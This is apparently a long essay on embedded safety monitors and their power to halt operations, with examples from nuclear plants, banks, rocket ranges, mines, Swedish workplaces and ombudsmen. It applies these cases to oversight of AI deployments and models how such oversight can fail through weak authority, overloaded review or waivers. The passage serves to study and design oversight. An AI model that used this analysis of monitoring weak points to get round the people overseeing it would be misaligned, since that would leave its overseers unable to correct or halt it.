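# When an embedded safety monitor can actually stop a deployment

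## What an embedded safety monitor is and what a stop requires

An embedded safety monitor is a person who works inside an organisation to watch its safety and answers at least partly to someone outside its line of command. The operator is the organisation being monitored, whose activity might have to halt. American nuclear plants have had such monitors on site since the late 1970s, and banks and slaughterhouses have them too. AI developers now place their own staff with customers, and some have let outside evaluators into their own offices.

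In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the US Department of War (the newer name for the Department of Defense) for use on classified networks. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI promised that its engineers would help the government "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". Cleared researchers hold security clearances, and alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI wrote that these researchers would "help improve systems over time" but did not mention any power to stop one. "In the loop" could mean that the work needs the researchers' consent, or only that they get a copy of the report afterwards.

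### The kinds of monitor

The most familiar kind of embedded safety monitor is the resident inspector. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two at every nuclear power plant, and no inspector may stay at one plant for more than seven years. They visit control rooms, read the operators' logs and watch tests of important systems. When they find a serious problem, they report it to the plant's operators and to NRC management, and the agency then considers whether to take enforcement action. The inspector mainly provides information, and much of the power to act on it belongs to NRC officials outside the plant.

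Under the U.S. Code's *Appointment of examiners*, a bank examiner may investigate all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and must then report to the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who supervises such banks. The Comptroller's office (OCC) conducts a full on-site review of most national banks every 12 to 18 months, according to its *Examinations Overview*. The largest banks have had resident examiners, though American Banker reported that a review for the OCC recommended removing them.

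An ombudsman takes complaints from staff or the public, looks into them independently of management, and as a rule can only recommend.

In aviation, a company's own employees can act for the regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates some checking because it lacks the resources to do it all itself. Under the scheme described in the FAA's *Delegated Organizations*, an aircraft manufacturer may approve design changes to its own products on the agency's behalf, while a team of FAA engineers and inspectors oversees the work. The employees who approve the changes act for the government but work, in the words of the U.S. Code, "under the supervision of" the authorised company whose designs they judge.

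An embedded auditor, called an embedded evaluator in AI, is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company, which makes the Claude models, had begun to give such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier compared the idea to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the newsletter writer SE Gyges objected that METR has only the authority that Anthropic grants, and that Anthropic can take it back. A bank cannot revoke its examiner's authority. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedding may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a developer's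 decisions.

The last group is a vendor's staff at a customer's site. Most are forward-deployed engineers, whose job is to make the product work there. OpenAI's job advertisement *Forward Deployed Engineer, Gov* describes people who "embed" with government customers where "delivery is urgent". The practice is growing fast. OpenAI (2026) set up a separate company in May to place such engineers with businesses, and by July it was on course to have hundreds of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). A forward-deployed engineer is not a monitor in the sense used here, even if he sees more of what a customer does with a model than anyone else at the developer. The safety researchers in the Department of War agreement come closer. They answer to OpenAI, which offers its personnel in the loop as "additional assurance" against use for autonomous weapons or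 mass surveillance. This suggests that their job includes some watching.

### What there is to stop

A deployment is a trained model made available to people for real work. Unlike a reactor, which is one machine in one place and can be shut down in one act, a single AI model may serve thousands of customers at once, so "stop the deployment" can mean at least four things of very different scope.

The smallest stop is a single refused request, where the model declines or a filter blocks the exchange. OpenAI runs a "safety stack" around its models, which includes classifiers (programs that sort requests or answers into allowed and forbidden). Goldman's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that if a model refused a task, the government would not force the company to make it comply. No person has to act at the moment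 of refusal. A human monitor has influence earlier, when someone decides what the system should refuse, and the customer may want fewer refusals. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) published a contract document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon both replied that the document was a draft and that the phrase is not in the contract they signed.

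A larger stop ends one of the customer's uses of the model and leaves the others in place. A customer can rule out a use in advance. The Department of War, for instance, affirmed to OpenAI that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the services without a new agreement. To end a use already under way, someone must be able to distinguish it from everything else the customer is doing with the same model.

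A developer can also cut the customer off altogether. OpenAI says that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. Ending use can be slow even when the customer wants to stop. When President Trump ordered federal agencies in February 2026 to cease all use of Anthropic's technology "immediately", he also gave the Department of War and other agencies six months to phase it out, as Goldman reported.

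Finally, the developer can withdraw the model from everyone. This is feasible only while the model runs on servers the developer controls and nobody else has downloaded a copy. Each step up costs more and affects more users who have done nothing wrong. If a monitor can only threaten to end the whole contract, it will seldom judge a danger serious enough to do so, and the operator will know that.

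### Formal and real authority

Whether a monitor can bring about any of these depends only partly on rank. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority from real authority. Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, under law, a contract or an organisation's own rules. Real authority is effective control over what gets decided, whoever holds the right. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's directors but often little control over them.

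In their model, a boss and a subordinate face a choice among several projects, with the option of doing nothing. At first neither can tell the projects apart, and at least one is so bad that anyone choosing blindly would rather do nothing. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. Each can raise that probability through more effort, which they would rather avoid. The boss's favourite project is worth *B* to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth α*B* to the boss on average, where α is above 0 and at most 1 and measures how closely their interests coincide.

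The boss has the formal right to choose. If she is informed, she takes her favourite, whatever the subordinate proposes. If she is uninformed and he is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because α*B* is better than the nothing she would get by herself. Her expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − the cost of her effort,

and the subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Put in some illustrative numbers: the boss is informed 20% of the time and the subordinate 90%. Then she decides in 20% of cases, he decides in 72%, and in the other 8% nobody knows anything and nothing happens. She could have overruled him every time.

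The researchers have no rank in the Department of War. NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions* reports that a few days after the agreement, Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions". He also said that the Department would listen to the company's expertise on how the technology applies, but not to its opinions about military actions. On the hopeful reading of OpenAI's phrase, an officer who cannot judge whether a model is misreading its inputs, but trusts a researcher who can, may well do what the researcher advises.

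But a halt differs from the model's projects because a commander who ignores a call to halt still gets whatever the deployment was already producing, while a boss who ignores the subordinate's proposal gets nothing. The commander therefore needs a positive reason to listen. Suppose a halt would lose her 1 unit of value but prevent an accident that would lose 20. She should halt if she thinks the warning has more than a 1-in-20 chance of being right. If the accident would lose only 2, she should halt only if she thinks the warning is more likely right than wrong. Aghion and Tirole discuss a similar case in which the subordinate may start a project without permission and the boss can stop it later at some loss. She then stops it only when letting it run would lose more than stopping it, so smaller problems continue.

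Trust matters for the same reason. A commander who thinks that safety researchers always favour caution will discount what they tell her and may ask for proof. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other party can check without effort, from soft information, which cannot be checked and so counts only as a suggestion. A log that shows a model acting outside its permissions is hard information, while a researcher's sense that the model has started to behave oddly is soft and probably the more common form of early warning.

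A monitor's influence also depends on who else is informed. Aghion and Tirole find that urgency increases a subordinate's real authority, because the boss has little time to investigate and is more likely to approve whatever is proposed. That would help a monitor who was the only one with a proposal. But in the middle of an operation, the boss's own staff may well be proposing to go ahead, in which case urgency gives control to them.

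### The five links of a stop

Authority, formal or real, is only part of what a stop needs. Five things have to happen:

1. The monitor learns of the danger in time.
2. The monitor has the right to call a halt.
3. The monitor chooses to call it.
4. The operator, or whoever controls the system, carries it out.
5. The halt holds until someone has fixed the danger.

Real authority can substitute for the second link, because a monitor without the right to halt a deployment can persuade someone who has it. The stop then depends on that person's willingness as well as the monitor's. Independence and legal protection work mostly through the third link, because they change the consequences a monitor faces for speaking up. That link is hard to observe from outside. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting how often bosses overrule their subordinates, with a correction for subordinates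 who keep quiet because they expect a refusal. So a monitor who has never been overruled may be very influential or may never have asked for anything.

If the links are independent, the chance of a successful stop is the product of their separate chances. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose each of five links works 90% of the time. The chance of a stop is then 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so an arrangement that looks good at every point fails about two times in five. If one of the links works only 10% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.066. Perfecting one of the four good links would raise that only to 0.073, whereas raising the weak link to 50% would raise it to 0.33. A small improvement to one link increases the overall chance by that improvement times the product of the other four links' chances, so the same improvement helps most at the weakest link. This is why a monitor with excellent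 access but no power to halt a deployment gains little from still better access.

Real links are not independent, however, so the product can be too high or too low. Five links that each work 90% of the time produce a stop anywhere from 50% of the time, if they always fail on different occasions, to 90%, if they always fail together. The chain with the bad link produces a stop at most 10% of the time, however the failures overlap.

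Aghion and Tirole's model gives one reason for the dependence. The more likely the boss is to decide for herself, the less effort the subordinate puts into finding things out, because his findings will less often settle the matter. A monitor who expects an override (a senior person's decision to continue despite the objection) has the same reason to look less hard, so a weak fourth link weakens the first. They also show that a subordinate whose interests differ greatly from the boss's may withhold information, because a better-informed boss overrules him more often.

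Pressure also causes links to fail together. Suppose every link works 95% of the time on ordinary days and 50% of the time on urgent ones, and one day in ten is urgent. Each link then works about 90% of the time on average. The stop works about 70% of the time overall, compared with 59% if the links failed independently, but only 3% of the time on urgent days.

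## The legal and technical power to halt an operation

A monitor's power to halt an operation can take at least five forms. In the strongest, the monitor ends the operation directly and needs nobody's cooperation. In the weakest, the monitor reports a danger to a higher body and waits for it to decide. Roughly in order of strength, with an example of each, they are:

| Form | Example | Grounds | Who can reverse it | Who permits a restart |
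|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | A flight control officer destroys a straying rocket | Preset limits, lost tracking or the officer's judgement | Nobody | No restart is possible |
| Stop order | A mine inspector orders miners out | Imminent danger | The inspectorate, a review commission or the courts | An inspector |
| Withheld approval | A safety office declines to approve a launch | Any missing approval | The range commander, by waiver | The safety office |
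| Provisional stop | A Swedish safety representative halts work | Serious and immediate danger to life or health | The labour inspectorate | The representative if the employer accepts the stop, otherwise the inspectorate |
| Referral upward | A mine inspector reports a danger that is not yet imminent | Conditions that may become an imminent danger | The review commission or the courts | The Secretary of Labor, after a public hearing |

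### The officer with the destruct switch

The US Space Force owns two national launch ranges. On flights that use a ground-controlled destruct system, a mission flight control officer can destroy the rocket by sending it a command. Space Systems Command's (2022) safety instruction for the ranges it operates makes the officer the "sole decision-making authority" on whether to do so.

Analysts make most of the decision in advance. They place destruct lines on a map so that debris from a rocket destroyed there would not reach protected areas. During the flight, a display shows where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped at that moment. If valid tracking data show that this point will cross a destruct line, the officer may end the flight. The officer may also end the flight if the rocket is flying erratically and seems too dangerous to leave alone, even if it has not crossed a line.

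Losing track of the rocket can be reason enough to destroy it. Analysts calculate the earliest time at which a rocket flying in the worst possible direction could endanger people outside the limits. If no sensor has found the rocket by then, the officer may terminate the flight, even without evidence that anything has gone wrong. Few other monitors can stop an operation because they lack information about it.

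The officer needs tracking data that arrive quickly and are hard to corrupt. Space Systems Command generally accepts a delay of less than 250 milliseconds between receiving the data and displaying them, and planners allow for the delay when they draw the lines. The tracking is not always fully separate from the launch customer's, because a customer may supply ground equipment that receives the rocket's telemetry (the data a rocket transmits about itself) if the range's safety office agrees first. Each tracking source must work at least 97% of the time, and no single fault may make a straying rocket appear to be on course. For launches from a pad, the range also posts observers on the ground and films the flight.

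The officer answers to the range commander, and the customer is outside that chain of command. The safety office writes the termination criteria and must approve any special rule a customer requests. Nobody may listen to the officer's communication circuits without the chief of safety's approval. Officers also practise destroying rockets in simulators.

The separation has limits, however. The range commander is responsible for getting launches done as well as for safety. Space Systems Command also buys launches for the Space Force, so on some missions the customer and the officer belong to the same command. The officer's decision in flight is protected mainly because it takes effect at once, so a superior who disagrees has no time to intervene and cannot undo it afterwards.

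RocketSTEM's *Behind the scenes of launch control* describes one use of this power. Seconds after an Antares rocket lifted off on the Orb-3 mission, an apparent turbopump failure disabled one of its two first-stage engines, and the rocket fell near the pad. Range safety officers used the termination system to stop the remaining engine. They could not save the rocket, and their power exists to protect people on the ground.

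When a launch fails before liftoff, the range keeps control of the restart. It assumes that a rocket in an unknown state could lift off without warning, so it keeps the destruct system ready. Crews generally wait 30 minutes after a failed ignition. The safety office then inspects the pad with the customer and lets people return to work when it judges the pad safe.

### Automatic termination

Software is now taking over the officer's job. A SpaceX Falcon 9 made the first launch with an autonomous termination system in February 2017, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. A computer on the rocket compares the flight with rules the safety office has approved and triggers the destruct system itself if the flight breaks them. A government representative checks the system until liftoff and can ask for a hold. After liftoff, no human decides whether to destroy the rocket.

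People on the ground still watch, but Space Systems Command allows the data they see to lag by up to about five seconds. They use it to locate debris and alert emergency services. Cost and speed are the main reasons for the change. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*, each automated launch from Florida's Eastern Range needs fewer people in mission control and about a dozen fewer facilities across the base.

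Automation removes one of the weakest points in the process of stopping a flight, which is that a human monitor may be reluctant to destroy an expensive rocket. But the safety office has to write down every ground for termination before the flight. Software can destroy a rocket for behaving strangely only if somebody has already defined what counts as strange, while an officer can also act on behavior that nobody foresaw. AI developers accept the same tradeoff when they rely on classifiers to refuse dangerous requests.

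The destruct system also has to work when triggered. During a Starship test flight in April 2023, the autonomous system apparently did not destroy the vehicle promptly. Aerospace America quoted one diagnosis that the system needed a "much longer detonation cord". It also reported that Charlie Garcia, an engineer at another company, thought venting visible just after three minutes may have been a failed attempt to destroy the vehicle. The system did activate on Starship's seventh test flight, in 2025. That was the latest confirmed use on any US rocket as of February 2025, according to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *Range safety*.

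### Stop orders in mines

A mine inspector can halt work by issuing a stop order, which the operator must obey at once even if it appeals, but has no switch to stop the work directly. Under section 107(a) of the Mine Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 30*, an inspector who finds an "imminent danger" in a mine must determine how much of the mine it affects and order the operator to remove people from that area and keep them out.

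The wording leaves the inspector little discretion once he has made the finding. He "shall" issue the order and does not need a superior's permission. He must put the order in writing, sign it, and describe the danger in detail. The U.S. Code's *30 USC 814* allows some people to stay, including officials whose duties take them there and qualified representatives of the miners whose presence is needed for the investigation.

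The order covers only the area in danger, so an inspector who finds a problem in one tunnel can clear that tunnel and leave the rest of the mine working. This makes the order easier to issue.

The operator must obey the order while contesting it. It has 30 days to apply to an independent review commission, which must promptly offer a hearing and may then uphold, change or cancel the order. In most disputes, a party who is likely to win can ask a judge for temporary relief, but Congress barred both the commission and the courts from suspending this kind of order in the meantime. The operator therefore bears the losses from an inspector's mistake until the case is over.

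Because a court cannot suspend the order during an appeal, the order is hard to defeat by delay. Suppose a halt costs an operator $1 million a day and an appeal takes 60 days. If a court could suspend the order on the first day, the operator would have a strong reason to appeal every time. Without that option, the operator usually does better to fix the problem and ask the inspector to come back.

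The inspectorate also controls the restart. People may not return until an inspector determines that both the danger and the conditions that caused it are gone. The miners' representative has the same right as the operator to go to the commission, and can use it to challenge a decision to lift an order. West Virginia's rule is stricter. Under *section 22A-1-15* of the West Virginia Code, before work resumes, the state must inspect the area thoroughly, and the operator must fix every violation linked to the danger and any others the inspection finds.

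An operator could still refuse to comply. The inspector cannot physically clear a mine, so the Secretary of Labor would have to ask a federal court for an injunction. The operator knows that the inspector's order is backed by a court that can punish disobedience.

The main weakness of this power is its high threshold. The review commission, FMSHRC (1991), cancelled an order against Utah Power & Light, ruling that an imminent danger is an impending threat that calls for immediate withdrawal, not a serious hazard that may cause harm at some future time. Two months earlier, FMSHRC (1991) had ruled on an order at the Golden Eagle coal mine in Colorado, where an inspector had measured methane above 1.5% in a passage. The commission agreed with a judge that this was not an imminent danger, partly because the gas had not reached an explosive level.

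Decisions like these may protect operators from overcautious inspectors, but they also encourage inspectors to wait. A monitor should act on a reading that is rising towards a dangerous level, yet such a reading may not be enough to justify the strongest order available. The threshold would be even harder to meet if an AI system's only warning sign were odd behaviour.

Section 104 of the Mine Act allows withdrawal orders for certain violations that create no imminent danger. Those orders depend on a breach of a specific safety standard, so they help only where a standard already exists.

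### Withheld approval

When work requires a monitor's approval, the monitor can stop it without issuing an order, simply by not approving it. For example, an American slaughterhouse cannot sell meat without an inspector's mark.

Launch ranges use this power until the moment of liftoff. For government and test launches, Space Systems Command requires the range's safety office to approve the flight plan, the safety package for prelaunch work, and the flight safety system. The office issues a Launch Safety Approval only after approving all three. A customer without this approval may lose its place on the schedule.

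The customer has to produce the evidence in advance. If it wants to supply its own tracking equipment for a flight with a ground-controlled destruct system, it must show more than 60 days beforehand that the equipment meets the requirements, and submit test procedures more than 30 days beforehand. A mine inspector must find and describe a danger, whereas the safety office does not need to prove that anything is wrong. It can wait until the customer has shown that the launch is safe.

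Approval also has to cover later changes to a system. Once the safety office has certified a customer's ground system for an automated flight, the customer may not alter its hardware or software without the office's agreement. The same problem arises with AI models, which developers update often, because consent to one version gives little protection if the operator can replace it the next week.

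During the countdown, the flight control officer can call a hold if the range's instruments do not meet the launch criteria, and can reclassify an optional instrument as mandatory. Some ranges may have a switch that lets the officer interrupt the firing sequence directly. The instruction also allows a voice line to the customer, in which case someone on the customer's side has to hear the call and obey it.

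Someone senior can override a refusal in advance by granting a waiver. The chief of safety may waive requirements that do not affect public safety. The range commander decides on waivers that do affect it, and may delegate that decision only to the vice commander. Waivers granted during a countdown must be recorded in writing, and the safety office reviews all waivers every year. These rules make one person answerable for each waiver, though that person can still grant a bad one.

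The FAA licenses commercial launches and can immediately suspend or terminate any launch that it considers a threat to public safety. The range commander can stop a licensed launch if the range is not ready to support it, but only under the terms of the launch company's agreement with the range. The commander therefore has more power over a military rocket than over a private one on the same range.

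### The Swedish safety stop

In Sweden, ordinary employees who serve as safety representatives have the power to stop work. Every workplace with at least five regular workers must have at least one representative. The local union usually appoints them, typically for three years. They keep their ordinary jobs, so they work for the operator but owe their role as representatives to their colleagues.

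Under chapter 6, section 7 of Sweden's Work Environment Act, a safety representative may halt work that poses an immediate and serious danger to someone's life or health. The stop is provisional and lasts only until a higher body confirms or lifts it. According to the Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Suspension of work by safety representatives*, the representative tells the employer that the work must stop, then writes down what he reported and why. A spoken instruction is enough for the stop to take effect. He does not have to be an engineer or carry out measurements. A standard form, Pappers' *Skyddsombudsstopp enligt 6 kap 7 § arbetsmiljölagen* (2024), covers the risks, the harm that might follow if work continued, and management's view. Under the Act, the representative does not have to pay for damage that a stop causes.

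If the employer accepts that the danger is real, it fixes the problem, and work resumes when the representative agrees that it is safe. The authority need not be involved. If the employer disagrees, it has to call the authority, which normally inspects the workplace the same or the following day and sometimes decides by telephone. The authority then either prohibits the work or allows it to resume immediately. Both sides have three weeks to appeal to a court.

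The stop gets much of its force from the requirement that the employer call the authority. If a representative had to persuade the authority before work stopped, the representative would lose whenever the authority was slow. Because work stops first, delay hurts the employer, who then has a strong reason to get a decision quickly. The fast review also makes it safer to give this power to someone without technical training, because a mistaken stop should halt work for only about a day.

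The authority, known in Swedish as Arbetsmiljöverket, publishes the number of stops that employers bring to it. Its annual reports for 2020 and 2025 give these figures:

| Year | Disputed stops | Inspections that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 67 | 38 |
| 2019 | 83 | 42 |
| 2020 | 171 | 110 |
| 2021 | 103 | 62 |
| 2022 | 103 | 47 |
| 2023 | 90 | 39 |
| 2024 | 76 | 31 |
| 2025 | 112 | 51 |

The pandemic caused the 2020 peak. Of that year's 171 cases, 103 concerned the coronavirus, and more than 40 came in April and May, mostly about a shortage of respiratory protection in health and social care. The rise of almost half between 2024 and 2025 has no such explanation. Health and social care had the most cases in 2025, with 36, followed by education with 19. The most common reasons were threats and violence, and poor indoor environments.

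Sweden has about 96,000 safety representatives, according to figures from unions and a newspaper survey in Arbetsmiljöverket's *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024), so there was about one disputed stop for every 860 representatives in 2025. The Swedish figures offer little evidence that monitors often halt work over trivial matters or use the power as a bargaining tool, as critics of stop powers sometimes fear, but they leave out every stop that the employer accepted.

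The annual tables count cases and inspections but not how many stops the authority upheld, so they are less useful for judging whether the representatives were right. Many cases end without a decision because the authority gets the employer and the representative to talk, and they settle the matter themselves. In a settlement, the employer may have conceded a real danger or the representative may have backed down, and the tables count both outcomes the same way.

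Once a stop reaches the authority, the dispute moves there too, as a case from the pandemic shows. After a safety stop at the Serafen care home in Stockholm, the authority banned close work with patients there on 7 April 2020, with a fine for disobedience, until staff wore adequate protection, which meant visors together with masks. The representative's judgement was then no longer the main issue, and anyone who wanted the work to resume had to deal with the authority. Two days after the ban, the authority attended a conference that the association of Swedish municipalities and regions had called, with other agencies present. The national ombudsman (JO) later investigated the authority's conduct, as described in *Granskning av Arbetsmiljöverkets ageranden i fråga om personlig skyddsutrustning*.

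The right has one exception that matters for military uses of AI. Safety representatives in Sweden can stop work in jobs such as nursing and bus driving, but according to Legislationline's *Swedish Work Environment Act* (1977), they may not interrupt military exercises.

### Referral to a higher body

A nuclear resident inspector reports dangers but leaves any shutdown order to the NRC. The inspector still has some real authority, because the plant's operators know an order could follow and may well act on the report. If they do not, the plant keeps running while the NRC decides.

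Mine inspectors have a similar procedure for slower dangers. Section 107(b) of the Mine Act covers conditions that are not yet an imminent danger but might become one, that existing technology cannot effectively fix, and that leave no reasonable assurance that mining can safely continue. The inspector cannot order anyone out under this procedure, but sends a notice to the operator, with copies to the Secretary of Labor and the miners' representative. The Secretary investigates, holds a public hearing if an interested party asks for one, and then either cancels the notice or orders people out of the area. The order lasts until there has been a further public hearing and a finding that the problem is gone.

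Many worries about advanced AI are more like this case than like a tunnel full of gas, because the harm is some way off and nobody yet knows a reliable technical fix. It is reasonable to want more than one person's opinion before halting an operation on such grounds, but mining continues during the investigation. The ban on temporary relief applies only to imminent-danger orders, so an operator that loses at this stage may ask for the order to be suspended while it appeals.

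Safety representatives in Sweden can both stop work and refer problems to the authority, so the use of the two powers can be compared. A representative who sees a problem but no immediate danger can ask the employer to fix it and, if the answer is unsatisfactory, ask the authority to rule. The authority received 469 such requests in 2025, about four times the number of disputed stops. Some of this difference is to be expected, since most hazards at work are presumably not immediate dangers to life. Asking for a ruling may also be easier than stopping work. Monitors who have both powers appear to refer most problems, which weakens the argument that giving them the power to stop work would cause constant disruption.

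### Two defaults

These powers differ in what happens when the monitor does nothing. A mine or a reactor keeps running unless someone stops it ("go unless stopped"), while a rocket stays on the pad until the safety office approves the launch ("no go without consent").

At liftoff, the default for a rocket launch changes from holding to continuing. On the pad, waiting does little harm, so the rocket should stay where it is if nobody acts. In flight, waiting is impossible and the only way to stop is to destroy a very expensive vehicle, so the flight continues unless the officer or the software intervenes. The rule about lost tracking partly reverses this, because it allows the officer to end a flight simply for lack of evidence that it is safe.

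The default matters most when the monitor is absent, overworked, uncertain or afraid. Suppose an operator makes 1,000 changes to a system each year, 10 of them dangerous, and the monitor has time to examine a random 200 and always judges correctly. Under "go unless stopped", the monitor will on average catch 2 dangerous changes and miss 8. Under "no go without consent", all 10 dangerous changes are blocked, but so are, on average, 792 safe ones that nobody has examined.

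Which is better depends on how much harm an accident would do compared with a delay. If holding back one change does 1 unit of harm, holding back all 800 does 800 units. Holding them all back prevents 8 accidents, so it is worthwhile only if each accident would do more than 100 units of harm. For small edits to a chatbot's tone, "go unless stopped" is clearly the sensible choice. For a change that gives a model control over weapons or power stations, an accident could easily do more than 100 times as much harm as a delay.

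A rule requiring the monitor's consent can fail when there are too many changes to review. If 800 safe-looking changes are in the queue, the operator will press the monitor to hurry, and the monitor may start approving changes without reading them. The 8 that are dangerous would then all go ahead. The operator can also ask a senior official for waivers until the requirement has little effect. A consent rule therefore needs either enough monitors for the volume of work or a narrow definition of what requires consent.

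A rule that requires consent works poorly for an AI model's individual answers, which are too numerous for a person to approve. It works better for decisions that are few and large, such as allowing a new kind of use, a new version of the model or a new connection to outside equipment. The bar on intelligence agencies in OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War is a rule of this type, but the company gives the consent, not its safety researchers.

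## Overseers who can only recommend a halt

Some overseers can neither order a halt nor withhold consent. They investigate and send recommendations to someone who is free to ignore them. A few have their recommendations followed nearly every time. How they achieve this matters for OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War, because its published terms give the safety researchers no power beyond advice.

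### Ombudsmen

Sweden created the first parliamentary ombudsman in 1809 to check that officials obeyed the law, and many countries have copied the idea. Britain's Parliamentary Ombudsman, created in 1967, investigates complaints that a government department has caused injustice through maladministration, such as long delays or wrong advice. The Ombudsman has the same powers as a High Court judge to demand documents and question witnesses, but can only recommend an apology, a payment or a change of procedure, not order one. If a department refuses, the Ombudsman's last resort is a special report to Parliament.

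In a Commons exchange in April 2026, recorded in Westminster Brief's *State Pension Age Changes*, an MP put compliance with the Ombudsman's recommendations at 99%. That figure may overstate the Ombudsman's authority, because most recommendations cost a department little, and an ombudsman who wants to keep a good record has a reason not to ask for what a department will refuse. A halt is usually expensive, so departments' responses to costly recommendations are a better guide to whether advice to halt would be followed.

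### The women's pension case

In 1995 Parliament decided to raise women's state pension age from 60 to 65, in stages from 2010. Many women born in the 1950s complained that nobody had told them in time. The Ombudsman found that poor decisions at the Department for Work and Pensions had delayed its letters to them by 28 months. In March 2024 the Ombudsman put fair compensation at £1,000 to £2,950 for each of six sample complainants and said that other women who had suffered injustice should get a remedy too. A flat-rate scheme would have cost an estimated £10.5 billion, according to Which?'s *Waspi ruling*.

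The government refused in December 2024. Campaigners went to court, and during the case it emerged that officials had left a 2007 research report out of their advice to ministers. The minister agreed to reconsider, but refused again in January 2026. The UK government's *Government's new decision* (2026) accepts the finding of maladministration and apologises for the delay, but rejects the Ombudsman's reasoning about injustice. The 2007 research had found that only 30% of people in their forties, and 59% of women in their fifties, read any of an unsolicited pension forecast. Ministers concluded that earlier letters would have made no difference to most of the women, that many already knew the pension age was rising, and that nobody could now work out who had lost out because of the delay.

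This is a serious argument, and the Ombudsman had accepted that some of the women suffered no injustice. But the evidence is indirect, because the forecasts showed how much pension people might get, not when they would get it.

The department had its own research and view, and it would have had to find the money. The Ombudsman had no information that the department lacked, and so had little real authority beyond the power to embarrass. The Ombudsman wrote to a parliamentary committee to express disappointment (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from Paula Sussex*, 2026), and another committee challenged the minister in March. When an MP asked about compensation schemes in October, a minister just referred back to the government's decision (UK Parliament, *State Retirement Pensions*, 2026).

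English courts put some limit on refusals. In the Bradley case, four people who had lost most of their occupational pensions challenged a minister for rejecting the Ombudsman's findings about misleading official information. The Court of Appeal held in 2008 that such findings do not bind a minister, but that he needs cogent reasons for rejecting the finding itself. It is not enough that he prefers another view, even a rational one, according to WLR Daily's *R (Bradley and others) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2008).

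A year later, the court in *Equitable Members Action Group* (2009) held that this test applies directly only to findings of maladministration or injustice, not to recommendations. A minister who refuses a remedy has to defend that choice in Parliament, as Oxford University Press' *Chapter 13 notes on key cases* explains. The pension decision follows the same division, conceding the delay but refusing the payment. This division would be awkward for a safety monitor, because an operator would need good reasons to reject its finding that a system is unsafe, but the test would not directly cover its recommendation to switch the system off.

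### An ombudsman inside detention centres

The US Office of the Immigration Detention Ombudsman placed staff inside the facilities it oversaw. Congress created it within the Department of Homeland Security, which also includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains immigrants. Its staff could inspect detention centres without notice and interview detainees in private. The heads of ICE and the border agency had to respond to its recommendations within 60 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §205*, but did not have to follow them.

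In fiscal year 2023, the office's case workers visited more than 100 facilities a month, according to Democracy Forward's *RFK v. DHS complaint* (2025), which lawyers for three nonprofits filed against the department. The office received 12,664 complaints that year, only 282 of them through its website. *Denouncing Into the Void* (Isacson, Cuéllar Torres and Horan, 2026) quotes a congressional staff member who said the office "could fix things in real time". Case workers on site could evidently get some problems fixed without any power to give orders.

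On 21 March 2025, DHS told nearly all employees of the office and two other oversight offices that it was abolishing their jobs. A DHS spokesperson called the three offices "internal adversaries that slow down operations". After the nonprofits sued, DHS announced in May that the offices would continue to exist, and the judge then dismissed the request for a preliminary injunction as moot. By December, the detention ombudsman's office had 5 people, down from 118.

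The office received 280 complaints in the nine months after the cuts, about 3% of its former rate. Ronald Sartini, the official running it, attributed the drop mainly to the absence of case workers from the detention centres. Isacson and colleagues, who write for two advocacy groups, also reported that DHS had taken down posters explaining how to complain, and that the office accepted complaints only through an English-language web form. Sartini testified that the remaining staff could manage, and pointed to 22 inspections. Lawyers for former employees replied that the office had announced every inspection days ahead and sent only one or two people to each, without medical experts.

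The immigration detention ombudsman's office closed in May 2026. DHS told ABC News that Congress had shut it through a funding law (*Independent agency overseeing misconduct in immigration detention facilities shut down*, 2026). But GAO, Congress's auditor, maintains that the ombudsman's post still exists in statute.

Under the U.S. Code's *Ombudsman for immigration detention*, the ombudsman is "independent of Department agencies and officers" but reports directly to the Secretary of Homeland Security. That protected the office from the people who ran detention, but not from the Secretary, who approved the cuts. A judge in California set up a different arrangement in July 2026, after detainees at the Adelanto centre sued ICE. Two independent monitors will make unannounced visits and report monthly, according to NPR's *The system meant to protect ICE detainees has collapsed* (2026). A court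 order gives them access, so ICE cannot remove them by cutting a budget.

### Data monitoring committees

In a large clinical trial, patients receive either the drug or a placebo at random. During the trial, the patients and their doctors do not know who got which, and the sponsor (the company or agency paying for the trial) usually does not see the results. A data monitoring committee of outside doctors and at least one statistician reviews the results for each group as the trial runs and advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop it.

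Looking at the results early creates a statistical problem. A test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when used once will do so about 14% of the time if the committee applies it at five equally spaced looks. Committees therefore agree in advance on stopping boundaries, which say how large a difference must be at each look before they consider stopping. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary, a common choice, demands strong evidence early on. With five looks, the difference must exceed about 4.6 standard errors at the first look, 3.2 at the second and 2.0 at the last. (A standard error is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce.)

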